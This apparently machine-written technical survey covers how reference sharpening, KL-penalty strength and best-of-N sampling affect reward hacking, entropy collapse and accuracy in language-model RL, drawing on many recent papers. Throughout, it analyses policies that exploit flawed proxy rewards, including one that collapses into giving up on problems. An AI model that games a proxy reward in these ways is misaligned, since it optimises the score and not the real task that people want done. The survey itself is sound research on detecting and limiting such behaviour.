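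Sharpening changes both factors. In the example, the reward model misjudges only the exploit, by 3 points, so ε is 3 × √0.01 = 0.30. Sharpening to α = 2 lowers ε to 0.043. For the comparator that always gives the unusual answer, ε · √W falls from 1.34 to 0.60. The worst-case loss more than halves, although finding that answer takes almost ten times as many draws.

For one exploit and one good answer, C cancels and ε² · W changes by a factor of

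(π_ref(exploit)/π_ref(good answer))^(α−1)

Here that is 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. Sharpening lowers the bound if the exploit is rarer than the desired answer, and raises it if the exploit is more common. This calculation keeps the reward model fixed.

### Why a large N invites hacking

Best-of-N returns the exploit whenever it appears in the batch, because the exploit has the highest proxy reward. The next table shows this for the four-response example.

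| Draws | Exploit returned, α = 1 | Mean true reward, α = 1 | Exploit returned, α = 2 | Mean true reward, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.65 | 0.02% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 | 0.08% | 0.996 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.3% | 0.997 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 | 19% | 0.81 |

With the original reference, four draws are nearly enough to avoid the poor answer, and each draw after that mostly adds another chance of finding the exploit. Sharpening delays the decline by a factor of about 48 but does not prevent it.

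The general bound by Huang and colleagues has the same two parts. If rewards run from 0 to R, best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at most about

R · W · log(R/ε)/N + ε · √N

up to constant factors, once N is large enough. The first term is the risk of not having drawn a good enough response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the damage from reward errors, and it grows, because larger batches are more likely to include rare responses that the reward model badly overrates.

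At the best N, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) rather than ε. If ε = 0.01, that is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring the other factors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N can't do better than this at any N. The number of draws controls both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model, and no single value is right for both.

Best-of-N does achieve the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter coverage condition. This condition uses the uniform coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of π_c(y)/π_ref(y), while W is the average of that ratio over the comparator's responses. Suppose a comparator behaves like the reference except on one response, which it gives 1 time in 10,000 and the reference gives 1 time in 100 million. W is then about 2, but the uniform coefficient is 10,000. When the two coefficients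 are close, setting N to the uniform coefficient times log(R/ε) is nearly optimal. Both equal 1 divided by the reference's accuracy when answers are either right or wrong and the comparator is the reference restricted to right answers.

### A pessimistic sampler

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose separates the number of draws from the degree of trust in the reward. It aims for the distribution

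π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ)/b

where b sets the strength of regularization and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum when the penalty is the χ² divergence, which averages the squared gap between π(y)/π_ref(y) and 1, in place of KL. A response's probability now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. The sampler works in three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference, score them and use the scores to estimate λ.
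2. Go through a batch of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − λ).
3. Return the first one accepted, or an extra unfiltered draw if none is.

The procedure is pessimistic because it limits how far a high score can raise the probability of a rare response. In the four-response example, the exploit gets 21% of the probability with b = 0.1, compared with over 99.9% under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. At b = 0.68, the exploit's share is 4.4% and mean true reward is 0.956, slightly above the highest value best-of-N reaches. But below b = 0.02, the policy returns only the exploit.

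With the right b, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε · √W, which matches the lower bound. For any fixed b, the guarantee holds however large N is. The method needs about R/b draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while sampling from the ordinary KL target by the same accept-or-reject method can take about e^(R/β).

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic sampler on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. When a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single ordinary sample, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic sampler by 12.4%. The comparison favours the pessimistic sampler, because they tuned b but held N fixed. Many of the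 differences were within the margin of error, which they suspect is because answers were scored only as right or wrong, the best case for best-of-N.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably because they use a different measure of success, the win rate. This is the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh sample from the reference, with ties counting half. They argue that this measure suits chat and creative writing, where people say which of two responses they prefer and nobody observes a numerical true reward.

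They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the rate ε_pw at which it and the true reward disagree about which of two random samples is better. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes the squared error 100 times larger but changes neither best-of-N's choices nor ε_pw. In the four-response example, ε_pw is 1.6% at α = 1 and 0.04% at α = 2.

For coverage, they use the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference's:

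X_M = Σ max(0, π_c(y) − M · π_ref(y))

If the comparator always gives the unusual good answer, X_M reaches zero at M = 20 with the original reference and at M = 191 with the sharpened one. Sriraman and Block prove that any method can fall short of the comparator's win rate by about the minimum of M · ε_pw + X_M over M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. No method can manage with substantially fewer draws, even with a perfect reward model.

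The conclusion changes because a win rate limits how much one response can add to the score. Suppose almost all responses have a true reward of 1, and one in a thousand has a true reward of 100. Always giving an ordinary response instead of the rare one lowers the average reward by 99 points. If the rare response had a true reward of 2, the drop would be 1 point. The loss in win rate is the same in both cases, because always giving the rare response wins about 99.95% of comparisons and an ordinary response wins about 50%. The cases that Huang and colleagues use against best-of-N depend on rare responses with very large rewards, and such responses hardly affect the win rate.

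The two results are compatible, and the choice between average reward and win rate as a goal depends on the task. A breakthrough or disaster in one answer out of a thousand shows up in the average reward but not in the win rate. When answers are only right or wrong, the two goals are equivalent.

Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking when N is too large, even if performance is measured by win rate. Sriraman and Block's remedy, which is simpler than the χ² sampler, is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by proxy reward. As N grows, no response's probability can exceed M times its probability under the reference. With M = 2, the exploit's probability in the example levels off at 2% and mean true reward at 0.98. They prove that the χ² sampler can do arbitrarily worse by win rate, but they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where performance does not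 need to hold up at every N.

### What training never samples

Reinforcement learning repeats this search at every step, usually with small groups of samples. A group of eight from the four-response reference includes the unusual good answer 34% of the time, compared with 4% for the sharpened version. When the group doesn't include that answer, the update contains no information about its reward.

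*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that an absent answer can lose probability even if it is correct. With right-or-wrong rewards, the exact target at α = 1 never gives a correct answer less probability than the reference does. At α = 2, it can. If both good answers in the example count as correct and the exploit counts as wrong, the α = 2 target gives the unusual answer 0.7% as β approaches 0, compared with 5% under the original reference.

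Finite groups break the guarantee even at α = 1. If a group has G samples and response y appears n(y) times, the policy that best fits the group is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(n(y) · A(y)/(βG))/Z′

where A(y) is the advantage, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. For a response that did not appear, n(y) is 0 and its probability is simply divided by Z′. Fan and colleagues prove that Z′ exceeds 1 whenever every correct answer in the group was likelier under the reference than every wrong one. All the absent answers then lose probability, whether they are right or wrong.

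Suppose a group of eight contains five copies of the usual good answer and three of the poor one. With advantages scaled as in GRPO, the formula lowers the probability of the unusual answer from 5% to 4.0% at β = 1 and to 0.07% at β = 0.1. A single gradient step makes only part of this change, but the next group is then less likely to include the unusual answer, so its probability can keep falling over later steps.

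Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on pictures of Persian cats, each represented by a fixed list of numbers, and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct. Over 500 steps, every version settled on one of the two labels, depending on early sampling noise. Larger groups delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. Training only on Persians also reduced accuracy on Siamese cats, and larger groups made that drop larger.

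Their main remedy gives correct answers more weight on questions where few samples succeed. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-14B's average chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 76.4% with GRPO to 78.8%. Average single-attempt accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.2%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

### Entropy and the limits of training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy while training 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps used up 73% of the entropy that the models lost and produced 76% of their gain in accuracy. Within a run, accuracy R and entropy per token H closely followed

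R = −a · e^H + b

with constants a and b that depended on the model and the data but not on the RL algorithm. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

The formula implies that accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero, and that the gain still available from a starting entropy of H is a · (e^H − 1). In the study described in the opening section, longer SFT lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. If a stayed the same, that drop would halve the available gain, but the ceiling would not move, because the sharper model would start further along the same curve. Showing that a low-entropy start leads to a worse final result requires comparing training runs from different starting points.

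Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, because other teams have seen different patterns with other models or with training data from another policy. Their main runs had no KL penalty. When they added one toward the starting model, entropy stabilized but accuracy fell. An entropy bonus had little effect at coefficients of 0.001 and below, stabilized entropy without improving accuracy at 0.005, and made entropy explode at 0.01.

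A more selective penalty worked better. Most of the entropy loss comes from a few tokens that are already likely and have a high advantage. Cui and colleagues applied a KL penalty to just 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens, measured against the recent policy that had generated the samples instead of the original reference. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Preserving the ability to explore therefore differs from staying close to the reference, which can itself be narrow.

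### Starting from an over-trained model

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu) compares starting points that differ only in the length of SFT before RL. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, longer SFT raised single-attempt accuracy before RL, but the ranking reversed after RL. The model with one pass of SFT reached its best chance of solving a programming problem within ten attempts, 0.806, at step 250, while the model with 5.8 passes peaked at 0.481 at step 50.

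They attribute the failure to the way GRPO compares samples within a group, which provides no gradient when every sample fails. If a model succeeds with probability p, all eight samples in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^8, which is one half at p = 8.3%. By step 200 the over-trained model's success rate was 2%, so about 85% of groups contained no success. Doubling the group size only halves the success rate at which half the groups contain no success, and adding entropy regularization during RL did not rescue the collapsed model.

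A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, kept its entropy above 0.185 nats at every length of SFT, and its ranking did not reverse. Aphale and Liu suggest rejecting starting models with entropy below 0.18 nats, but that threshold is tentative because the experiment covered only two models and 40 test problems. The best later result had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy before RL and −0.75 with single-attempt accuracy, so the experiment can't separate low entropy from other effects of long SFT. Related work on mathematical reasoning found the same reversal and attributed it to the mismatch between SFT data and the model's own responses.

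Several other studies also find that a more varied starting model benefits more from RL:

- In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a starting model with higher entropy improved slowly at first and then overtook one from standard SFT.
- *PriFT* (2026) compares several SFT methods. One of them, DFT, gave a stronger model before RL than standard SFT but gained less from RL, especially when the measure was success within 16 attempts. The paper's own method kept a broader spread of entropy across tokens and gave the best overall results after RL.
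- *SED-SFT* (2026) reports better RL results on mathematics after adding a diversity term to SFT, with a mask that leaves out tokens where there is little room for alternatives.

More entropy is useful only if it falls on reasonable alternatives. SFT does not score the model's own attempts, so it provides no signal about whether added entropy opens up valid lines of reasoning or just adds noise, as *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Applying an entropy bonus to only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an average score of 52.3, compared with 50.4 for applying it to all tokens. The paper also finds that entropy bonuses introduced during RL often help little, because SFT has already narrowed the model.

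RL can create a poor starting point for later training. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that training on one goal can make the behaviour needed for a later goal too rare to sample within a fixed budget, even while performance on the first goal improves.

These experiments mainly concern the initial policy. Aphale and Liu used β = 0, so their runs had no reference. The results apply to a sharp reference when the same model is both the initial policy and the reference. Starting from a more varied model while keeping a sharp reference would help at first, but the KL penalty would then pull the policy back toward the reference's narrow distribution.

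### References that are confident without data

A reference can also be sharp where nothing justifies it. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots whose reference policies imitate an expert. For each state, the reference gives a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². A neural network learns both by maximizing the probability of the expert's actions.

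This training provides no information about states that the expert never visited, so the reference's variance should ideally be large there. Instead, it was lower there than in states the expert had visited, and it kept shrinking toward zero as training went on.

As noted earlier, the KL divergence from such a reference becomes enormous as its variance shrinks. The paper's proposition shows that the gradient does too. The algorithm adjusts each action a in the direction that improves the objective, and the reference contributes

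∇ log π₀(a) = −(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

The push on the policy has size |a − μ₀|/σ₀², where a is an action and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference policy's mean and variance. For a fixed gap between a and μ₀, the push grows without limit as σ₀² goes to zero. If the gap is 0.1, its size is 10 at a variance of 0.01 and 100 at a variance of 0.001. The policy is then pushed very strongly toward an action that may be a bad guess.

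Raising a normal distribution to the power α divides its variance by α, so sharpening multiplies this gradient by α. Reducing the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 is the same as sharpening with α = 10. Rudner and colleagues tested this range by fixing the reference's mean at a policy with 60% of optimal performance and varying only the variance. As the variance shrank, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the robots learned slowly or not at all.

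The effect should be milder in language models, because they choose among discrete tokens and have no gradient with respect to the action. Sharpening with α = 10 multiplies the reference's log-odds between two tokens by 10, a large but finite change. Language models can still become overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that models whose entropy collapses more severely during RL also become more poorly calibrated.

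To fix this, Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This reference is sharp near the demonstrations and broad elsewhere, so the penalty enforces imitation only where there are demonstrations. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, the new method reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while the previous leading method needed four times as many.

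To check that the variance was responsible, they gave several references the same mean, which on its own succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, they succeeded close to 100% of the time. Giving the neural networks a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not fix the problem, because a minimum does not make the reference less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. On a running task, the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with 15. But its computing time grows with the amount of data. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12, so the method would be hard to apply to a language model's training data.

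In unfamiliar situations, Rudner and colleagues spread the reference's probability widely, so the agent tries different actions. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic reference instead has the agent ask for help. Exploration is harmless in a simulator with a correct reward, but with a flawed reward it makes exploits easier to find.

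## Experiments that vary reference sharpness and reward weight together

In the four-response example, the best β depended on α. With a sharper reference, the reward could be weighted more heavily before the exploit lowered true reward. An experiment that varies only α or only β can therefore miss the best combination. Few experiments have varied both, and most of those used rewards based on checking answers against a known solution, which gives the policy little opportunity for reward hacking.

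### HedgeTune: tuning only the reward's weight

Khalaf and colleagues keep α at 1 and tune how strongly the reward influences sampling. Their method, HedgeTune, works with samplers that draw several responses from the reference and choose among them by proxy reward. Each sampler has a parameter, such as N in best-of-N. Increasing it raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference. They define reward hacking at sampling time as a fall in average true reward once this parameter passes some threshold, while proxy reward and divergence keep rising.

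HedgeTune finds this threshold in four steps:

1. Collect responses from the reference, each with a proxy score and a true score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile, a number u between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate how fast average true reward changes as the setting increases.
4. Solve for the setting at which this rate is zero.

For soft best-of-N, the rate is the covariance described earlier. For best-of-N, it is zero when

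∫₀¹ r_true(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where r_true(u) is the true reward at percentile u. In a toy example by Khalaf and colleagues, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. With the peak scaled to 1, their formula gives an average true reward of 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws, 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. Solving the equation gives N ≈ 12.5.

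The method relies on a theorem that, as the setting increases, average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all such rewards. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 60th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-N, average true reward rises to 0.30 at N = 3, falls to about 0.03 near N = 25 and climbs to 0.63 at N = 1,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile increases. A developer who can't assume that should check a wide range of settings instead of stopping at the first solution.

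Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, a sampler that runs best-of-N with a random N equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sampler's KL divergence from the reference is within about 0.007 nats of the exact target's at the same average reward. It therefore approximates the α = 1 target with one setting to tune, while soft best-of-N has two.

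### What HedgeTune achieved

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small Pythia model. They used a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy reward matched these scores except among the highest-scoring summaries, where the researchers reversed the relationship. They measured how often the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% above that of a random one. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-N with a tuned reward weight did about 10% better than best-of-N, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries.

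In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies to imitate AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained each proxy on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with either accurate labels or 25% of labels randomized, then used it to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen weight reached the peak true reward of best-of-N, and its true reward then stayed almost level as N grew. With some proxies, true reward fell from the start, so it was best to ignore the proxy and sample from the reference. With others, true reward fell or stayed flat over a range of N and then rose, a pattern the researchers call reward grokking.

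HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration. These could come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use, since calibration has to happen only once for a given reference and proxy. A developer who changed α would have to recalibrate, because sharpening changes how often the reference produces each response and therefore each response's percentile.

### A proxy of chosen accuracy

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues calibrated α together with the reward's weight, 1/β. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA. Each question had two to five options and the model answered with a single letter, so they could compute the target policy exactly. Their synthetic proxy rewarded a wrong answer at an error rate they chose. They fitted both parameters to 200 questions by gradient ascent on accuracy, then tested the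 result on another 4,041.

Without the proxy, LLaVA scored 63.4% when its answers were sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer, the limit α → ∞. Following the proxy alone gives the proxy's accuracy. The calibrated combination generally beat both. The best α was close to 0 when the proxy was very accurate, since following the proxy was enough, and larger when the proxy was moderately accurate. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B gave similar results.

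Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose a question has four options and the proxy picks the right one with probability q, otherwise choosing a wrong one at random. If its errors are independent of the reference's and the reference's probabilities are accurate, the proxy's choice multiplies that option's odds by 3q/(1 − q). At α = 1, a proxy that awards 1 point to its chosen option should therefore have a weight of

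1/β = ln[3q/(1 − q)]

The reward's weight is 3.3 for a proxy that is right 90% of the time and 1.1 for one that is right half the time, so the ratio of α to the weight is 0.30 for the first proxy and 0.91 for the second. As with tempering, which answer is most likely depends only on this ratio.

The formula gives a weight of zero when the proxy does no better than guessing, and a negative weight when it does worse. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. The best weight was negative below about 40% accuracy, roughly chance level on these questions, because a proxy that is reliably wrong helps to rule answers out. When they fixed α at 1 and did not allow negative weights, which is essentially HedgeTune, the weight fell to zero at about 40% accuracy and the policy reverted to sampling from the reference.

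Calibrating α can therefore make better use of an unreliable reward, but this test is easier than open-ended writing. Every question has one right answer, so losing the other answers does no harm. Each question also has at most five options, so the proxy can't reward an exploit that the reference produces once in a million tries. When the proxy is useless, changing α from 1 can gain only about as much as always taking the most likely answer, which gains 2.7 points here.

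An earlier experiment came closer to open-ended use. As an additional comparison, *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule that returns the sample with the highest value of

r(y) + c · log π_ref(y)

where r is a learned proxy reward and c is positive. In the notation used here, c = β(α − 1), so the rule favours the samples that a sharpened reference would favour. Its improvement over plain best-of-N was marginal. The paper's main proposal instead favours responses that resemble the reference's other samples.

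### Pooling four models

Wang and colleagues also replaced the reward with other language models. One of four small models wrote up to 200 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored every solution by its average log-probability per token. They used 200 problems to calibrate a weight for each model's score and tested on the other 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over batches of 20 to 200 solutions. The best-of-N column shows the most accurate of several simpler rules, which used either one model's scores or the unweighted sum of the models' scores.

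| Reference | Single sample | Best-of-N | Weighted pool, sampled | Weighted pool, highest score | Weight on itself | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% | −0.04 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% | −2.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

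The two weaker references received weights near or below zero on their own scores, while the two stronger ones received large positive weights. It is tempting to read these as values of α, but the scores are averages over tokens. For a solution of T tokens, a weight of w on the reference's own score gives its probability an exponent of

1 + (w − 1)/T

At 200 tokens, the exponents are 0.995 for Gemma, 0.983 for Qwen2, 1.08 for Qwen3 and 1.04 for Phi. A weight near zero therefore leaves the reference almost unchanged instead of flattening it completely, and even a weight of 17 sharpens it only slightly.

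Weak models may have received so little weight because their errors overlapped with those of stronger ones. Wang and colleagues derive the best weights for yes-or-no questions, assuming that the models' log-odds for the right answer are jointly normally distributed across questions. Suppose these log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 for both a judge and a reference, with a mean of 1 for the judge and 0.5 for the reference. If their errors are independent, the judge should get twice the reference's weight, and the pair is right 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the judge alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the reference's best weight is zero. At 0.8 it is negative, because subtracting the reference's score cancels errors they share. A reward model built from the same base model as the reference may also share many of its mistakes, and sharpening the reference would then add less protection.

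Much of the improvement for the weaker references probably came from Phi, which had by far the largest weight in their pools. A single sample from Phi scored 81.5%, higher than any pool in which another model wrote the solutions. When Phi wrote the solutions, every method improved on that score by only a few points. Calibration still mattered for the other three references, since equal weights scored 5 to 10 points lower than the best calibrated version.

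### Sweeps of α and β in training

Mittal and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training models with four objectives in the same RL framework. One objective used only the task reward, which checks the final answer. Another combined that reward with a KL penalty toward π_ref^α. The other two used likelihood alone and π_ref^α alone, without the task reward, and produced the collapses described earlier. For the combined objective, they tried α = 1, 1.25, 2 and 4 with β = 0.01 and 0.0001.

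They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,000 steps and tested it on three difficult mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The next table averages the results across the three. Each cell gives the accuracy on a single attempt, followed by the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| α | No task reward (β = ∞) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% / 35.6% | 26.1% / 44.1% | 32.4% / 53.3% |
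| 1.25 | 26.3% / 47.8% | 27.5% / 48.9% | 31.5% / 51.1% |
| 2 | 16.5% / 30.4% | 23.7% / 44.8% | 31.3% / 50.7% |
| 4 | 16.6% / 25.9% | 19.1% / 31.8% | 30.1% / 53.7% |

Giving the reward more weight raised both numbers at every α. The task reward alone, without a KL penalty, scored 29.9% and 50.4%.

Mild sharpening helped when the reward had little or no influence. At β = 0.01, raising α from 1 to 1.25 added 1.4 points to single-attempt accuracy and nearly 5 points to the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. At β = 0.0001, the same change lowered both slightly. Mittal and colleagues conclude that combining sharpening with a task reward sometimes gives a marginal gain on hard problems. Even this marginal gain is uncertain, because each competition has only 30 problems. With each run's best checkpoint instead of its last, the averages at β = 0.0001 are 32.5% for α = 1.25 and 32.4% for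 α = 1.

The smaller models, tested on the easier MATH-500 benchmark, gained little or nothing from sharpening when the reward weight was high. The cells again show accuracy on one attempt and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, both at the end of training.

| α | Llama-3.2-3B, β = 0.01 | Llama-3.2-3B, β = 0.0001 | Qwen2.5-3B, β = 0.01 | Qwen2.5-3B, β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
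| 1 | 49.0% / 78.1% | 50.9% / 78.5% | 64.0% / 88.7% | 66.9% / 88.2% |
| 1.25 | 47.5% / 79.1% | 51.6% / 78.5% | 64.6% / 88.2% | 66.7% / 88.6% |
| 2 | 46.7% / 69.5% | 50.9% / 78.6% | 63.7% / 87.0% | 66.4% / 87.9% |
| 4 | 34.6% / 49.2% | 50.2% / 78.5% | 19.4% / 30.3% | 65.6% / 87.9% |

### Why a high α is harmful only at a high β

At α = 4, accuracy collapsed with β = 0.01 but hardly changed with β = 0.0001. The likelihood bonus from the derivation of the target, β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y), accounts for the difference. Suppose a short wrong answer is 100 nats likelier under the reference than a full correct solution, and a correct solution earns 1 point. The short answer's advantage from the bonus is then:

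| α | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.25 points | 0.0025 points |
| 2 | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| 4 | 3 points | 0.03 points |

At α = 4 and β = 0.01, the regularized objective is higher for a response that gives up on the problem than for one that solves it. Holding response length fixed also prevented the model from collapsing into giving up, and with the same α and β, Llama then scored 45.8% and Qwen2.5 scored 64.0%.

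At β = 0.0001, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts was about the same at α = 4 as at α = 1, but this is weak evidence that strong sharpening preserves coverage. The exact target at α = 4 raises the odds between two correct solutions to the fourth power, however small β is. At β = 0.0001, though, a correct solution ten times likelier than another gets a bonus of only 0.0007 points, probably too little for training to act on. So these runs show what happens when the penalty is almost absent, whichever reference it uses. The measure would also miss some lost coverage, because a model that always solved a problem in the same way would still count as having solved it.

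Using one value of α throughout may also hide gains, because the same value can help on some problems and hurt on others. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adjusts α during sampling without an external reward. The method measures whether answers that many samples agree on also tend to have higher likelihood, and raises α when they do. Because it uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, it could sharpen a model further toward a mistake the model makes consistently.

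### Small or absent KL penalties

Lambert's account of recent recipes suggests that training with answer checkers often works well with a very small β or no KL penalty. Dymetman cites work that rejects the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the starting model as the reference and β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In the versions that trained stably, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. This also held on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, where staying close to the starting model might be expected to help. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs or outputs of computer programs, no penalty worked better than β = 0.1.

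In other experiments, the KL penalty made little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed it from three RL methods when training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Accuracy rose slightly for two of the methods and fell slightly for the third. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that the penalty had no noticeable effect on training in a task where an agent acts over many turns.

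A penalty can be useful when the responses come from an outdated policy. Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a copy of the model that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles with copies 5, 10 and 20 updates old. Training could become unstable without a penalty, and a penalty with β = 0.005 helped stabilize it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the RL method GRPO likewise collapsed without a penalty when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. However, those models trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the responses. That result is therefore weak evidence about how sharp a fixed reference should be.

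These results limit how much α can matter in such training, because at β = 0 there is no reference to sharpen.

### When the code optimizes a different penalty

Some training code does not optimize the KL penalty that it appears to. Software estimates the divergence from samples, and Shah and colleagues compare two estimators. For each sampled token, with ρ = π_ref(token)/π(token), they are

K1 = −log ρ

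K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both give the right divergence on average. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09, and both average 0.14.

Training depends on the gradient of the penalty, which differs between estimators. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding K1 directly to the training loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty only adds noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, using K3 in the reward made training collapse at every β they tried.

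Training was stable with K3 in the loss, a common choice with GRPO. But the gradient of this term is that of a forward KL divergence at each token, so the target π_ref^α · exp(r/β) only loosely describes these runs. At β = 0.05, subtracting K1 from the reward instead raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions, on average. Two experiments with the same stated reference and β can therefore give different results because they implement the penalty differently.

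### Resetting the reference

With a learned reward, lowering β and moving the reference can have different effects even when the formulas treat them as the same. Ackermann and colleagues consider training in rounds, with each round's result becoming the next reference. After k rounds at α = 1, the exact target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This equals one round with a coefficient of β/k. In their experiments, the two approaches did reach similar proxy rewards, but resetting the reference gave significantly higher true reward. Because the exact targets are the same, they look for the explanation in how training moves toward the target.

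Sharpening the reference at every reset would compound, so an α that is harmless in one round could sharpen the model considerably over a long run. If each round used the previous policy raised to the power α as its reference, the original reference would have an exponent of α^k after k rounds. Five rounds at α = 1.25 would give an exponent of about 3.1 and multiply the reward's weight by 8.2.

### The combination that remains untested

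None of these experiments varies α under a learned reward model while measuring true reward, reward hacking and diversity. Khalaf and colleagues compare proxy and true reward but keep α at 1. Wang and colleagues vary α with a faulty proxy, but on questions with one right answer. Mittal and colleagues vary α and β and measure success over repeated attempts, but their reward comes from a checker. Liu and colleagues use a learned judge and find similar reward hacking at every β from 0 to 0.1, but they do not vary α.

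The data from HedgeTune's more realistic test would allow a limited version of the missing experiment without new training. The 12,600 responses to each prompt already have proxy and true scores. With each response's log-probability under the reference as well, one could reweight the responses for different values of α and β and measure how varied the good ones remain. This would work only near α = 1, because 12,600 samples can represent log-probability differences of about 9 nats, and whole responses often differ by far more. Testing α = 2 would require samplers or training runs that target the sharpened distribution directly.
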